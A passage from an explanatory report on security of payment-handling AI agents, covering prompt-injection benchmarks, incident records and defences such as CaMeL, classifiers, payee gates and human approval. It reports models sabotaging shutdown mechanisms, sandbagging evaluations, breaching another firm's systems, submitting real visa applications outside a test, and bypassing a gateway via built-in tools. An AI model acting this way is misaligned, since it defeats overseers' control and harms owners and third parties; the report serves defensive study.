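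These comparisons have weaknesses. Nobody had adapted the attack to Reflection's policy, so the setup may look more effective than it would against a determined attacker. The competition's settings differed in their tasks and attackers' goals as well as their tools, and so did the settings behind Opus 4.6's 0% in coding and 17.8% on a graphical interface. None of these tests replaced one tool with a narrower one while keeping everything else the same. The invoice agent's owner would need that comparison before deciding whether to restrict its payments.

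On the present evidence, the model matters most when little else can stop a payment it decides to make. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* compared models in one such setup, and the average success rate ranged from 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to 10.7% for Sonnet 5. A fixed limit outside the model can make this difference irrelevant for the losses it covers, as the list of allowed payees did in the AP2 tests.

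A firm that builds an agent on another company's model therefore needs both the developer's results for the model, broken down by setting, and its own tests of the finished agent. In its request for information, NIST asks what model developers could disclose to make testing the finished agent easier. Anthropic's separate figures for coding, browsers and graphical interfaces are a useful start, but they can't account for a particular firm's tools, permissions and suppliers.

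### From success rates to lost money

An attack success rate is only one of the numbers that determine how much an agent will cost its owner. Suppose the agent reads N outside messages a month, a share h of them are hostile, the model follows a share a of the hostile ones, and a share b of the resulting payments get past the bank. If each payment is for an amount L and the firm recovers nothing, the expected monthly loss is

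N × h × a × b × L.

In this example, the firm's agent receives 200 messages a month, and one in 10,000 is hostile (h). If 2% of the hostile messages succeed (a), half of the resulting payments get through and each is worth €480, the firm loses an average of about 10 cents a month. If one message in 100 were hostile, it would lose €9.60. The numbers are invented, but they show that a precise value for a is of limited use when h could be wrong by a factor of 100. Benchmarks measure a but not h, because they put hostile text in front of the agent every time.

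The competitions also gave attackers advantages that a fraudster would rarely have. Participants in the later competition could see the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that take effect in a single turn, and warn against using them to measure security in real use. But fraudsters have other advantages, because they can practise privately on the same commercial model, spread an attack over several messages, and choose the firms with the weakest controls.

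Tests built on financial tasks share most of these limits. AgentDojo's bank, the cryptocurrency tasks in CrAIBench and the shopping tests of AP2 can all record whether an agent chose the wrong payment or product, but they don't include a bank's fraud department or a customer who disputes the charge. They also focus on attackers, so they would reveal little about an agent that paid the stationer twice by mistake. A simple utility score would record a failed task whether the agent paid the bill twice or never paid it.

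Published attacks can also be weaker than unpublished ones. Bazinska and colleagues withheld their best 210 attacks to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training models to pass the test. The withheld attacks had an average score of 0.56 across models, compared with 0.18 for the released ones, so a developer who reports a good result on the public version has passed a much easier test.

Evidence from real attacks would fill some of these gaps, but there is little so far. Zscaler tested an agent on the page with the false licence fee, and the agent paid when run on four of 26 models. That gives a rough value for *a*, but nobody has published how many agents visited the page.

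## Whether these risks are less understood than those of a model alone

The missing count of visits to Zscaler's page is one of many gaps in the evidence. Hossain and colleagues argue that security researchers have not kept pace with agents, and Mao and colleagues warn of "dangerous blind spots" in research on agents that handle money. A stronger claim is that people understand interaction risks less well than the risks of a model alone. The argument for this claim has five premises.

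1. Researchers have studied what goes into agents much more than the actions that do the damage.
2. The possible combinations of instructions, models and tools grow faster than anyone can test them.
3. Several companies each know part of an agent, and none of them sees the whole.
4. The researchers who study models, payments and markets work in separate communities.
5. Records of real incidents are few, and many come from companies that sell security products.

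Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "understand" means. Someone might understand a risk well enough to explain how the harm happens without being able to predict how often it will happen in a particular system. Researchers can explain most of the failures in earlier sections fairly well, but the premises are mostly about prediction.

### What the literature counts show

The best-known figures for the first premise come from the August 2026 review by Hossain and colleagues, who screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. They sorted the vulnerabilities in these papers into four layers, and a paper could count towards more than one layer.

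| Layer | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in text and other input | 56 (66%) |
| Brain | Reasoning and planning | 35 (41%) |
| Interaction | Exchanges with other agents, memory and shared environments | 24 (28%) |
| Action | Calling tools and running code | 4 (4.7%) |

They also found 47 papers that focused on attacks and 12 that focused on defences, a ratio of 3.9 to 1.

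The action layer's 4.7% share depends heavily on how the review classifies papers, so it is weak evidence that researchers have almost ignored tools. The review puts prompt injection under perception because the hostile text arrives as input. But if an email leads the invoice agent to pay a fraudster, the payment happens at the action layer. Counting the review's 36 papers on prompt injection under action too would raise that layer's share to between 42% and 47%, depending on how many of them it already includes. This would overcorrect, since a researcher can study prompt injection with a single prompt and no tools.

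The review's counts also vary. Its text counts four papers on the action layer, but its table of vulnerabilities cites nine different works for that layer. Elsewhere it counts 17 studies of defences, which would lower the ratio to about 2.8 attack papers per defence paper.

Other reviews classify the attacks differently. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, covered 116 papers and put prompt injection in the tool layer, so Chu describes that layer as heavily studied. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources and gave prompt injection its own class, which 38.8% of the sources covered. Attacks on tools, MCP and actions appeared in only 21.4% of the sources but made up about 25% of the 284 distinct attacks, the largest share of any class.

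Studies more consistently find a shortage of work on defences. Chu's collection has 64 papers on attacks and 18 on defences. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had tested the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of those cases, and it gave strong protection in 32. Hossain and colleagues suggest that academic incentives favour new attacks, and that testing a defence takes more work because it requires an agent with tools and an environment. Companies may know more than they publish, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cautions that the gaps in its counts may be narrower in industry.

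The reviews by Chu, Hossain and Truong-Le cannot settle whether these risks are less understood than those of a model alone, because all three excluded research on models outside agents. They can show only that researchers have neglected one part of agent security relative to another. Truong-Le and colleagues also excluded ordinary model errors, so their figures would omit any papers on cases like the double payment to the stationer, which involved no attacker.

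### Whether combinations outgrow testing

The order in which an agent uses its tools can affect the risk. For example, reading a stranger's email and then sending a payment is riskier than sending the payment first. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools, so ten tools give 90 pairs and fifty give 2,450.

Suppose a firm with fifty tools wants to test every ordered pair of them with four versions of its instructions and three models. There are 2,450 × 4 × 3 = 29,400 combinations. An evaluator would learn little from a single run of each, because the model's output varies. If the evaluator sees no harm in m independent runs, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/m, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs per combination, or 8.8 million in all. Longer sequences of tools would add many more.

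A sensible tester would not try every ordered pair of tools. Most pairs cannot cause the firm to lose money, because neither tool sends anything outside it. If only two of ten tools can pay or send messages, 18 of the 90 ordered pairs end with one of those two. A single run that calls all ten tools in sequence also covers 45 of the pairs, and a run in reverse order covers the other 45, though neither run shows how the agent would respond to different text.

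The number of possible tool combinations also can't explain why agents would be harder to understand than models alone, because nobody can test a model exhaustively either. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than the combinations of tools in any agent.

A better argument is that fewer people can use the results of testing an agent than of testing a model. When a developer tests a model, every customer can use the findings. A test of the invoice agent is useful mainly to one firm, which may have to repeat it after changing a tool. This matters because the benchmark results show that the same model's attack success rate can be several times higher with one set of tasks and tools than with another. In its March response to NIST's request for information, Anthropic (2026) wrote that testing an agent under realistic conditions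 rarely happens because it takes custom engineering work every time.

### Who knows what about an agent

Even a firm that wanted to test its agent thoroughly would lack some of the information it needed. The table shows who might know what in the case of the €480 payment to the fraudster.

| Party | Usually knows | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model was trained and how it did in tests | The firm's permissions, suppliers and bank records |
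| Agent builder | The instructions, the connecting software and the record of each run | The model's training and the code of tools that others host |
| Tool provider | The tool's code and the calls it receives | The owner's request and the agent's other tools |
| Bank | The payment order and the account's history | Why the agent sent the payment |

The bank could recognise an unusual payee but not know that an email had changed the account number. The model developer might know that its model sometimes trusts such emails without knowing that this agent could pay anyone. Combining what they know would reveal the danger, but neither company has a routine reason to share its information with the other. Anthropic told NIST that what individual companies learn often isn't shared outside them.

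The premise that knowledge of an agent is divided among several parties is mostly sound, though the division comes from how companies currently work and isn't inherent in agents. One company can develop both the model and the agent, as Anthropic does. The agent builder can also save every input to the model and every tool call it made, which is often enough to explain a failure afterwards. Knowledge of a model alone is also divided, since outsiders can't see the training data of most commercial models, but it is divided among fewer parties.

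*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale AI risks, proposes a mandatory list of an agent's components. The list would include the model, the connecting software, the tools and any third-party parts, with their versions and known weaknesses. It would help a firm find out which of its agents used a tool like postmark-mcp, but it would not show how the components behave together.

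### Separate research communities

Mao and colleagues argue that researchers are also divided by field. In their account, specialists in language model security treat finance as one more application and overlook features such as irreversible payments. Blockchain researchers study flaws in financial software but have not yet addressed wallets that a model controls. Financial technology researchers largely assume that a person is supervising, and older work on markets of software agents predates language models.

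These habits could affect what a study measures. A researcher interested mainly in the model might record a €480 card payment and a €480 cryptocurrency transfer as the same failure, although only the card payment is easy to reverse.

Mao and colleagues do not measure how separate the communities are, for instance by counting citations between them, but their search gives some indirect evidence of separation. Databases supplied only 37 of the 142 works they kept. They found the other 105 by following references and by adding material such as protocol documents and industry reports, which academic databases index poorly.

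The separation may already be shrinking. In March, Kim et al. (2026) wrote in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that earlier studies had not considered how to defend the whole system, and described their own survey as the first to do so comprehensively. Anyone who writes a survey has a reason to emphasise the gap it fills. But Chu's survey followed in April, Hossain and colleagues' in August and Truong-Le and colleagues' in November, and four such surveys in nine months suggest that the gap is attracting plenty of attention.

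### Thin records of incidents

In its response to NIST, Anthropic said that its list of threats came from its own research and simulated attacks, not from observed incidents. It added that most attackers still found phishing and ransomware more profitable than attacking agents. Cases may therefore be scarce partly because attackers rarely targeted agents, at least until this spring.

But some incidents go unnoticed. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation this summer. Developers then identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Hoefer (2026) describes another case in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government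 form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed this in October.

Definitions can also keep failures from being recorded. Anthropic notes that NIST's incident response guidance defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and that all seven of the guidance's examples begin with an attacker. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete last month's messages and those from a certain sender, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every message that fits either. Nobody attacked the agent and it had permission to delete email, so a firm that applied the definition strictly might not report the loss. It might not report the double payment to the stationer for the same reason.

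Many of the cases that do become public come from companies that sell protection, including Blue41, Invariant Labs, Koi and Zscaler. Their findings can still be accurate. A public database confirmed the change to postmark-mcp, and a security company may find faults that nobody else had a reason to look for. But these companies choose which cases to publicise and have little incentive to report how often agents encounter hostile text and ignore it, so nobody can calculate how often such attacks succeed.

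Outsiders can check many faults in a model by repeating a prompt. But to repeat the bunq test, they would need the same assistant with the same filters, and the published account doesn't name the model.

Governments have started to work on incident reporting. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing the process. Matias and Zhang argue that independent reporting has to extend beyond the leading developers, because people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many of them for finance and business. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, still lists as future work both sharing incident information and clarifying what model developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

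### Well-studied attacks and old principles

Researchers have not neglected all interaction risks. Prompt injection is one such risk, and Truong-Le and colleagues found more sources on it than on any other class of attack. Researchers know why it works and have measured it on dozens of models.

The theory is also older than language models. Least privilege, the confused deputy and McLean's work on combining secure systems all date from the last century. Anthropic describes many failures of agents' tools as familiar from earlier software, such as accepting unchecked outside input or granting far more access than a task requires. The invoice agent's owner can see without new research that a €420 payment doesn't require access to €30,000.

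These points largely refute the claim that nobody can explain interaction risks, but they are weaker against the claim about prediction. Anthropic argues that most security evaluation still focuses on whether attackers can manipulate the model, although the connecting software and the limits around it determine what happens next. Least privilege also remains hard to apply to an open-ended task.

### Models are poorly understood too

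The comparison also assumes that people understand models fairly well, but developers cannot examine a model and reliably predict whether it will obey a given sentence. Mallah cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 runs, and others in which models deliberately performed badly when researchers measured their abilities. The o3 result is partly evidence about an agent, because sabotage requires some means of acting. Still, it would be hard to argue from these findings that models are better understood than the systems built around them.

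An agent isn't necessarily as hard to understand as the model it contains, because a limit outside the model can make some of the model's behaviour irrelevant. If an agent can reach only an account that holds €300, with no overdraft, it can't lose more than €300 of its owner's money through payments, whatever the model does. Nobody can set a comparable limit on what a model might write. The owner may therefore know exactly how much the agent could lose through payments but have little idea how the model will respond to the next email.

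### What respondents told NIST

NIST's request for information is the nearest thing to a survey of expert opinion on agent security. It drew more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the filings. In NIST's own report, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that concern about these threats is holding back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the basic principles of computer security still apply but need adapting.

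Those who stressed the new threats usually pointed to the way agents combine unpredictable behaviour, delegated authority, memory and action over many steps. The Technology Policy Institute reports that the filings treated agents as different in kind from both chatbots and ordinary software. CCIA (2026), an industry association, named tool use and unpredictable reasoning as sources of risk but warned against overly prescriptive rules. Mackoul (2026), in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for a computing research organisation that securing agents is in many ways "fundamentally different" from past challenges.

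Yet the most common recommendation was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi were among those that recommended this. Mallah also accepted that least privilege and layered defences still apply to agents, but identified three gaps. Existing frameworks assume that a system has a fixed set of weak points and predictable outputs. They don't settle whose authority prevails when a user, a developer and a platform disagree, and they don't cover harmful behaviour that emerges among several agents.

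Established security principles can still apply to new threats. A stranger's email can mislead a model in a way that has no close equivalent in a conventional payment program, but a spending limit will reduce losses from both.

The respondents' agreement on new threats is weaker evidence than it looks. NIST asked about "unique" threats "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", which invited respondents to name some. It was comparing agents with conventional software rather than with models, and a threat can be new without being poorly understood. Many respondents also had something to gain, since companies that sell security products benefit from concern about new threats, and companies that sell agents may prefer additions to voluntary guidance over new rules.

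The agreement on testing is more telling because it came from respondents with different interests. Anthropic sells agents, while the Future of Life Institute campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, and both told NIST that evaluators need to test agents under realistic conditions. Mallah wanted tests that reproduce the full working environment, including every tool connection. Anthropic wrote that a significant gap was the lack of ways to assess how secure a given system is, rather than a lack of security technology.

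### The claim that survives

The general claim that these risks are less understood than those of a model alone is too strong. Researchers can explain prompt injection and excessive permissions at least as well as they can explain many faults in models, and the literature counts don't compare the two kinds of risk.

The owner of a particular agent usually knows less about how often its instructions, model and tools will combine to cause a loss than about how well its model resists standard attacks. The owner of an agent that handles invoices, for example, may find success rates for attacks on the model in the developer's published results. Nobody publishes a rate for that model with the owner's instructions, tools and suppliers, and a small firm probably couldn't afford to measure one.

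This narrower claim is most convincing for failures without an attacker, which reviews of attacks leave out and incident definitions can miss. It is less convincing for prompt injection, where benchmarks give at least a rough idea of which setups are vulnerable. The claim also concerns how often losses occur, and an owner who cannot estimate their frequency may still be able to limit their size. It could stop being true if developers built test environments that many firms could reuse and incident reports recorded the instructions, model and permissions involved.

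## Defences and what each can guarantee

The owner of an agent can protect it even though they may be unable to predict how often it will go wrong. Developers can train the model to resist hostile text, filter what it reads, or set the agent's plan before it reads anything from outside. Ordinary software can check each tool call, and a person can approve the important ones. Some of these defences only make a loss less likely, while others rule out particular losses, usually by also stopping the agent from doing some useful things.

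### Training the model

The best-trained models of 2026 rarely follow injected text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic hired, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. With no safeguard beyond the model itself, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from work on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so these figures don't show how often an attacker who had studied the newer models would succeed.

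Resistance also varies a lot between models, and price doesn't predict it well. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models on eight scenarios in which an attacker tried to make an agent misuse its tools. Claude Fable 5 refused in all eight. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model tested, refused in four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused in three. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call in any of five runs, so these are worst-case results. Still, a firm that switches models may lose much of its protection even if it changes nothing else.

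Training adds almost no burden for the agent's owner in daily use, but a model that resists an attack may not finish its job. In another of Kodathala's tests, which used AgentDojo's simulated bank, all 20 attacks on Fable 5 failed. The model completed all its tasks when there was no attack, but none when hostile text was present. If an attacker could do the same to the invoice agent, the attacker would get no money, but the cleaning company would not be paid.

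### Filters and classifiers

A filter inspects text before the model reads it and removes or flags anything suspicious. Many filters use a classifier, a model trained to sort text or actions into categories such as "safe" and "hostile". Developers can add a filter to an agent without retraining the main model, and it can stop crude or familiar attacks with few resources.

Attackers who adapt their methods to a defence have defeated many published defences, including all 12 that Nasr and colleagues tested, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*. A filter can also miss attacks that were not adapted to it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested a scanner from LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source security toolkit, on a few of AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent made unauthorised transfers in four of six attacked runs without the scanner and in four of six with it. In the other two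 runs, the agent never retrieved the hostile text, so the scanner failed in every run where it could have stopped an attack. Six runs are far too few to estimate a success rate.

A classifier can also check an agent's actions before they are carried out. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier compares each proposed action with what the user wanted and blocks actions that look destructive or reach outside the user's own systems. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in this mode. If the 72 scenarios used in the test were a random sample, attacks could still work in up to about 4% of scenarios. OpenAI's equivalent reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

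Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the same classifier with attacks designed to expose its weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a separate set of attacks, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. This is progress, but nobody can guarantee that the next change won't make the classifier miss attacks it now catches.

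Filters help least when a malicious document looks like an ordinary one. A fake invoice may contain only a supplier's name and the wrong account number, with no instruction to a model. A filter strict enough to reject it would probably reject many genuine invoices too.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that limits what can happen if hostile text deceives a model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it extends Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model that plans and never reads outside text, and another that reads outside text but has no tools.

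Applied to the invoice agent, CaMeL would work like this.

1. The planning model receives the owner's request, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions, but no emails or invoices. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results as variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
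3. A second, "quarantined" model reads each invoice and returns only the values that the program needs, such as the amount and the account number.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. An account number taken from an invoice carries a tag for that invoice, and so does anything the program computes from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy, which is a rule written in code. The policy examines the values and their tags, and the interpreter then makes the call, refuses it or asks the owner.

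The program might look roughly like this:

```
for invoice in find_invoices(month="November"):
    bill = quarantined_model("Extract payee, amount, account", invoice)
    if bill.amount < 500 and not already_paid(bill):
        send_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

An invoice might contain hidden text with instructions to email the firm's bank transactions to a stranger. The text may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step that sends transactions. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return a false account number. Willison's original proposal had no defence against that, so Debenedetti and colleagues added the tags and the policies.

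CaMeL's developers wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests by other researchers support this for security but found that CaMeL makes agents much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In AgentDojo's banking environment, *Kairos* (2026) also found no successful attacks, and CaMeL completed 36.1% of its tasks while under attack. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which added three agents from outside AgentDojo, found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31% of tasks.

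All three papers propose rival defences, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, so CaMeL might have completed more tasks if a team had tuned it carefully. But the results are similar enough to suggest that CaMeL does reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Agent-Sentry*'s tests, CaMeL completed no tasks on the three added agents, which handled shopping, daily errands and the programming site GitHub, because the planning model could not set out every step in advance. The invoice agent would have the same difficulty if one supplier sent a link to a website instead of an attachment.

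CaMeL is also much slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because it has to write a whole program where an ordinary agent only picks its next tool.

### What the security proof covers

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divide CaMeL's guarantee into two conditions. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. The second is that every tool call satisfies a security policy S.

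Let P(d) be the set of tool calls, with their values, that plan P makes when the outside data is d. An attacker who can write any part of d can then cause only calls in the set

R = { c : c ∈ P(d) for some d, and S permits c }.

The agent cannot make any call outside R, however persuasive the attacker is, but it may still make calls inside R that the owner would not want.

Control-flow integrity can hold even when the agent pays a false invoice. The plan is to pay every unpaid invoice under €500. If a fraudster sends an invoice for €480, the agent follows the owner's plan exactly by paying €480 into the fraudster's account. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that outside data can also influence which of the planned branches the agent takes. For example, a supplier who lowers a bill from €520 to €480 gets it paid without the owner seeing it.

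Only the policy can exclude the false invoice. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable rule: the agent must never send money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. This would stop the fraudster, but it would also stop the invoice agent from paying anybody, because every account number and amount comes from an outsider's document.

The owner therefore has to relax the rule. The new rule could require the account to match the firm's own list of suppliers, but let the amount come from the invoice if it is below €500. The fraudster's account would then fail the check, but an inflated bill from a real supplier would still pass if it was below that limit. The supplier list stops the fraud, and CaMeL ensures that no text in an invoice can make the agent skip the check.

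The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The owner's request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, count this as a limitation, since a user might paste in hostile text without noticing.
- The tool descriptions are trustworthy too, because the planning model reads them. A poisoned description could therefore corrupt the plan itself.
- Nobody learns secrets indirectly, for example from whether the agent takes a particular step. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL does not address such side channels.
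- The planning model has understood the request. A plan that takes "this month's invoices" to mean those due in November, when the owner meant those dated in November, satisfies the proof.

The guarantee also does not automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without additional policies. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated, and one sent messages. Hostile text in the database had no effect on the plans of the first two. But the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. This is an example of McLean's result that connecting secure systems can produce an insecure one.

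### Simpler patterns and newer versions

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep outside text away from an agent's decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six patterns, which all follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The table applies these patterns to the invoice agent.

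| Pattern | How the invoice agent would work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches the owner's request to a preset action and never sees the result | Anything that nobody preset is impossible |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any invoices | An invoice can change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each invoice and returns only a number or a yes or no | A false invoice can still count as an invoice |
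| Dual model | The planning model handles account numbers by reference, without reading them | A false account number can still reach the payment tool |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The same, unless a policy checks the number |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Hostile text in the invoices themselves |

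The patterns near the top are simple enough for a small firm to build. An agent that only needs to report which bills are due could use map-reduce and lose very little functionality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model, so they advise developers to build agents for narrower jobs. Models have become much more resistant to attacks since they wrote this in 2025, but their argument was about guarantees, and a lower attack success rate doesn't guarantee that any particular attack will fail.

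Researchers have extended CaMeL in several ways this year. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the fault in their three-agent system with a protocol that passes instructions and untrusted values between agents separately. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the protocol. Agents completed fewer tasks with the protocol, but the drop was smaller for more capable models.

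CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a diagram of possible steps, and a program called a model checker searches every path through the diagram for any that break a rule. For the invoice agent, one rule could be that no payment happens until the agent has listed the firm's transactions. If the checker finds a violation, the software describes the path to the planning model, which can then correct the plan. This can prevent mistakes as well as attacks, though it would not reveal that the transaction list omits card payments. CaMeLoT also sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops.

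*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The protected agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. Attackers could still deceive the model that read the screen, and extra checks either missed some of these attacks or blocked too many legitimate pages.

### Fixed checks on tool calls

A firm can enforce a payee list without CaMeL. The software that connects the model to its tools, or a separate gateway, can check every payment against fixed rules before it is sent. The check is deterministic, so its result depends only on the rules and the values in the call. The mandates described earlier work the same way, but also include the user's signature.

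*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compares two defences that each stopped every attack in a test. One was a warning in the model's instructions, and the other was a gate that blocked high-risk calls unless the platform had recorded a confirmation. The model with the warning also failed all 20 ordinary tasks, while the model with the gate completed them all. Behind the gate, the model still requested the harmful action in about half of the attacks, and the gate blocked it each time. The warning's result therefore depended on the model's behaviour, while the gate's depended on ordinary software. Yin designed both defences and the test, and no real people decided what to confirm.

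Fixed checks usually reduce an agent's usefulness less than CaMeL does, but they stop fewer attacks. *Kairos* tested Progent, which checks each tool call against permission rules, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Progent let through 8% to 10% of attacks, and the agent completed 72% to 74% of tasks under attack. Yin combined the gate with limits on the values in each call and tested the combination on the full set of banking tasks. The attack success rate fell from 4.3% to 0.5%, and the task completion rate fell by 6.9 percentage points. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a similar drop of 8.6 points in interactive use for its own enforcement layer.

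The attacks that still succeeded against Yin's combination exploited a gap involving passwords. Fixed checks typically have such gaps because they protect only against what somebody thought to write down. They also apply only to calls that pass through them. Kodathala found that when an agent program kept its own built-in tools alongside a gateway, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. A firm can rely on the check only after removing every other route to its money.

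A payee list can make an agent less useful without preventing any successful attacks. This happened when Kodathala added a list to two recent models on AgentDojo's bank. The list blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but no attack had succeeded against either model without it. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. The list would help if a model failed to resist an attack, but 20 attempts per model are too few to show how often that would happen.

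A spending limit of €500 per payment would still let a deceived agent empty the firm's €30,000 account in 60 payments. A monthly cap of €2,000 would limit the loss to that amount each month, whatever the model did. The software has to keep the running total itself, because the model could misread a total kept in its context window.

The table compares a fixed plan with a payee list and spending limit on four of the failures discussed so far.

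| Failure | A fixed plan alone | A payee list and a €500 limit |
|---|---|---|
| An email tells the agent to pay a stranger | Stops it, because the plan pays only invoices | Stops it |
| A false invoice for €480 gives the fraudster's account | Lets it through | Stops it |
| The agent pays the stationer again after the owner paid by card | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| The agent sends €4.20 for a €420 bill | Lets it through | Lets it through |

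The last two failures need more specific rules. Software could compare each payment with its invoice and keep a list of paid invoice numbers, including those paid by card. Neither check is technically difficult, but the owner has to foresee each mistake first.

### Asking a person

Approval can catch mistakes that no rule covers, because the person approving knows things that the agent doesn't. The owner would remember paying the stationer by card. But the protection depends on the person being attentive, and recent studies suggest that people often aren't.

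The largest test comes from Anthropic, which had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code. Once per session, the software replaced an ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers got used to saying yes, an effect called approval fatigue, and the share who rejected the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

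Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers might also have been more careful with their own files than in a test environment, where mistakes would not harm them. But evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A high approval rate is reasonable because most individual requests are harmless, but the contrast with plans suggests that people pay more attention when they have one meaningful decision to make.

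Approval requests are also often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

The evidence so far is discouraging on whether people do better by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on automated review, and the third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

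The group with standing rules did worst, letting through about 60% of the unrequested actions. The implied rates were roughly 40% for people asked to approve each action and 46% for automated review. Participants with standing rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them anyway, and somebody had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The three set-ups differed in several ways, so it is unclear why people with rules approved more.

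Yan's participants still caught far more than Anthropic's testers. They saw plain descriptions of at most 18 everyday actions, whereas the testers saw technical commands in much longer sessions. The comparison is loose, but it supports asking users rarely and in words they understand.

Several companies already reserve human approval for important actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of restriction in OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites, and refused the riskiest tasks. Microsoft told NIST that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The invoice agent could ask for approval only when a payee is new or an account number has changed, which might happen twice a month. The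 software should then show the new number, taken from the payment order itself rather than the model's summary, beside the old one.

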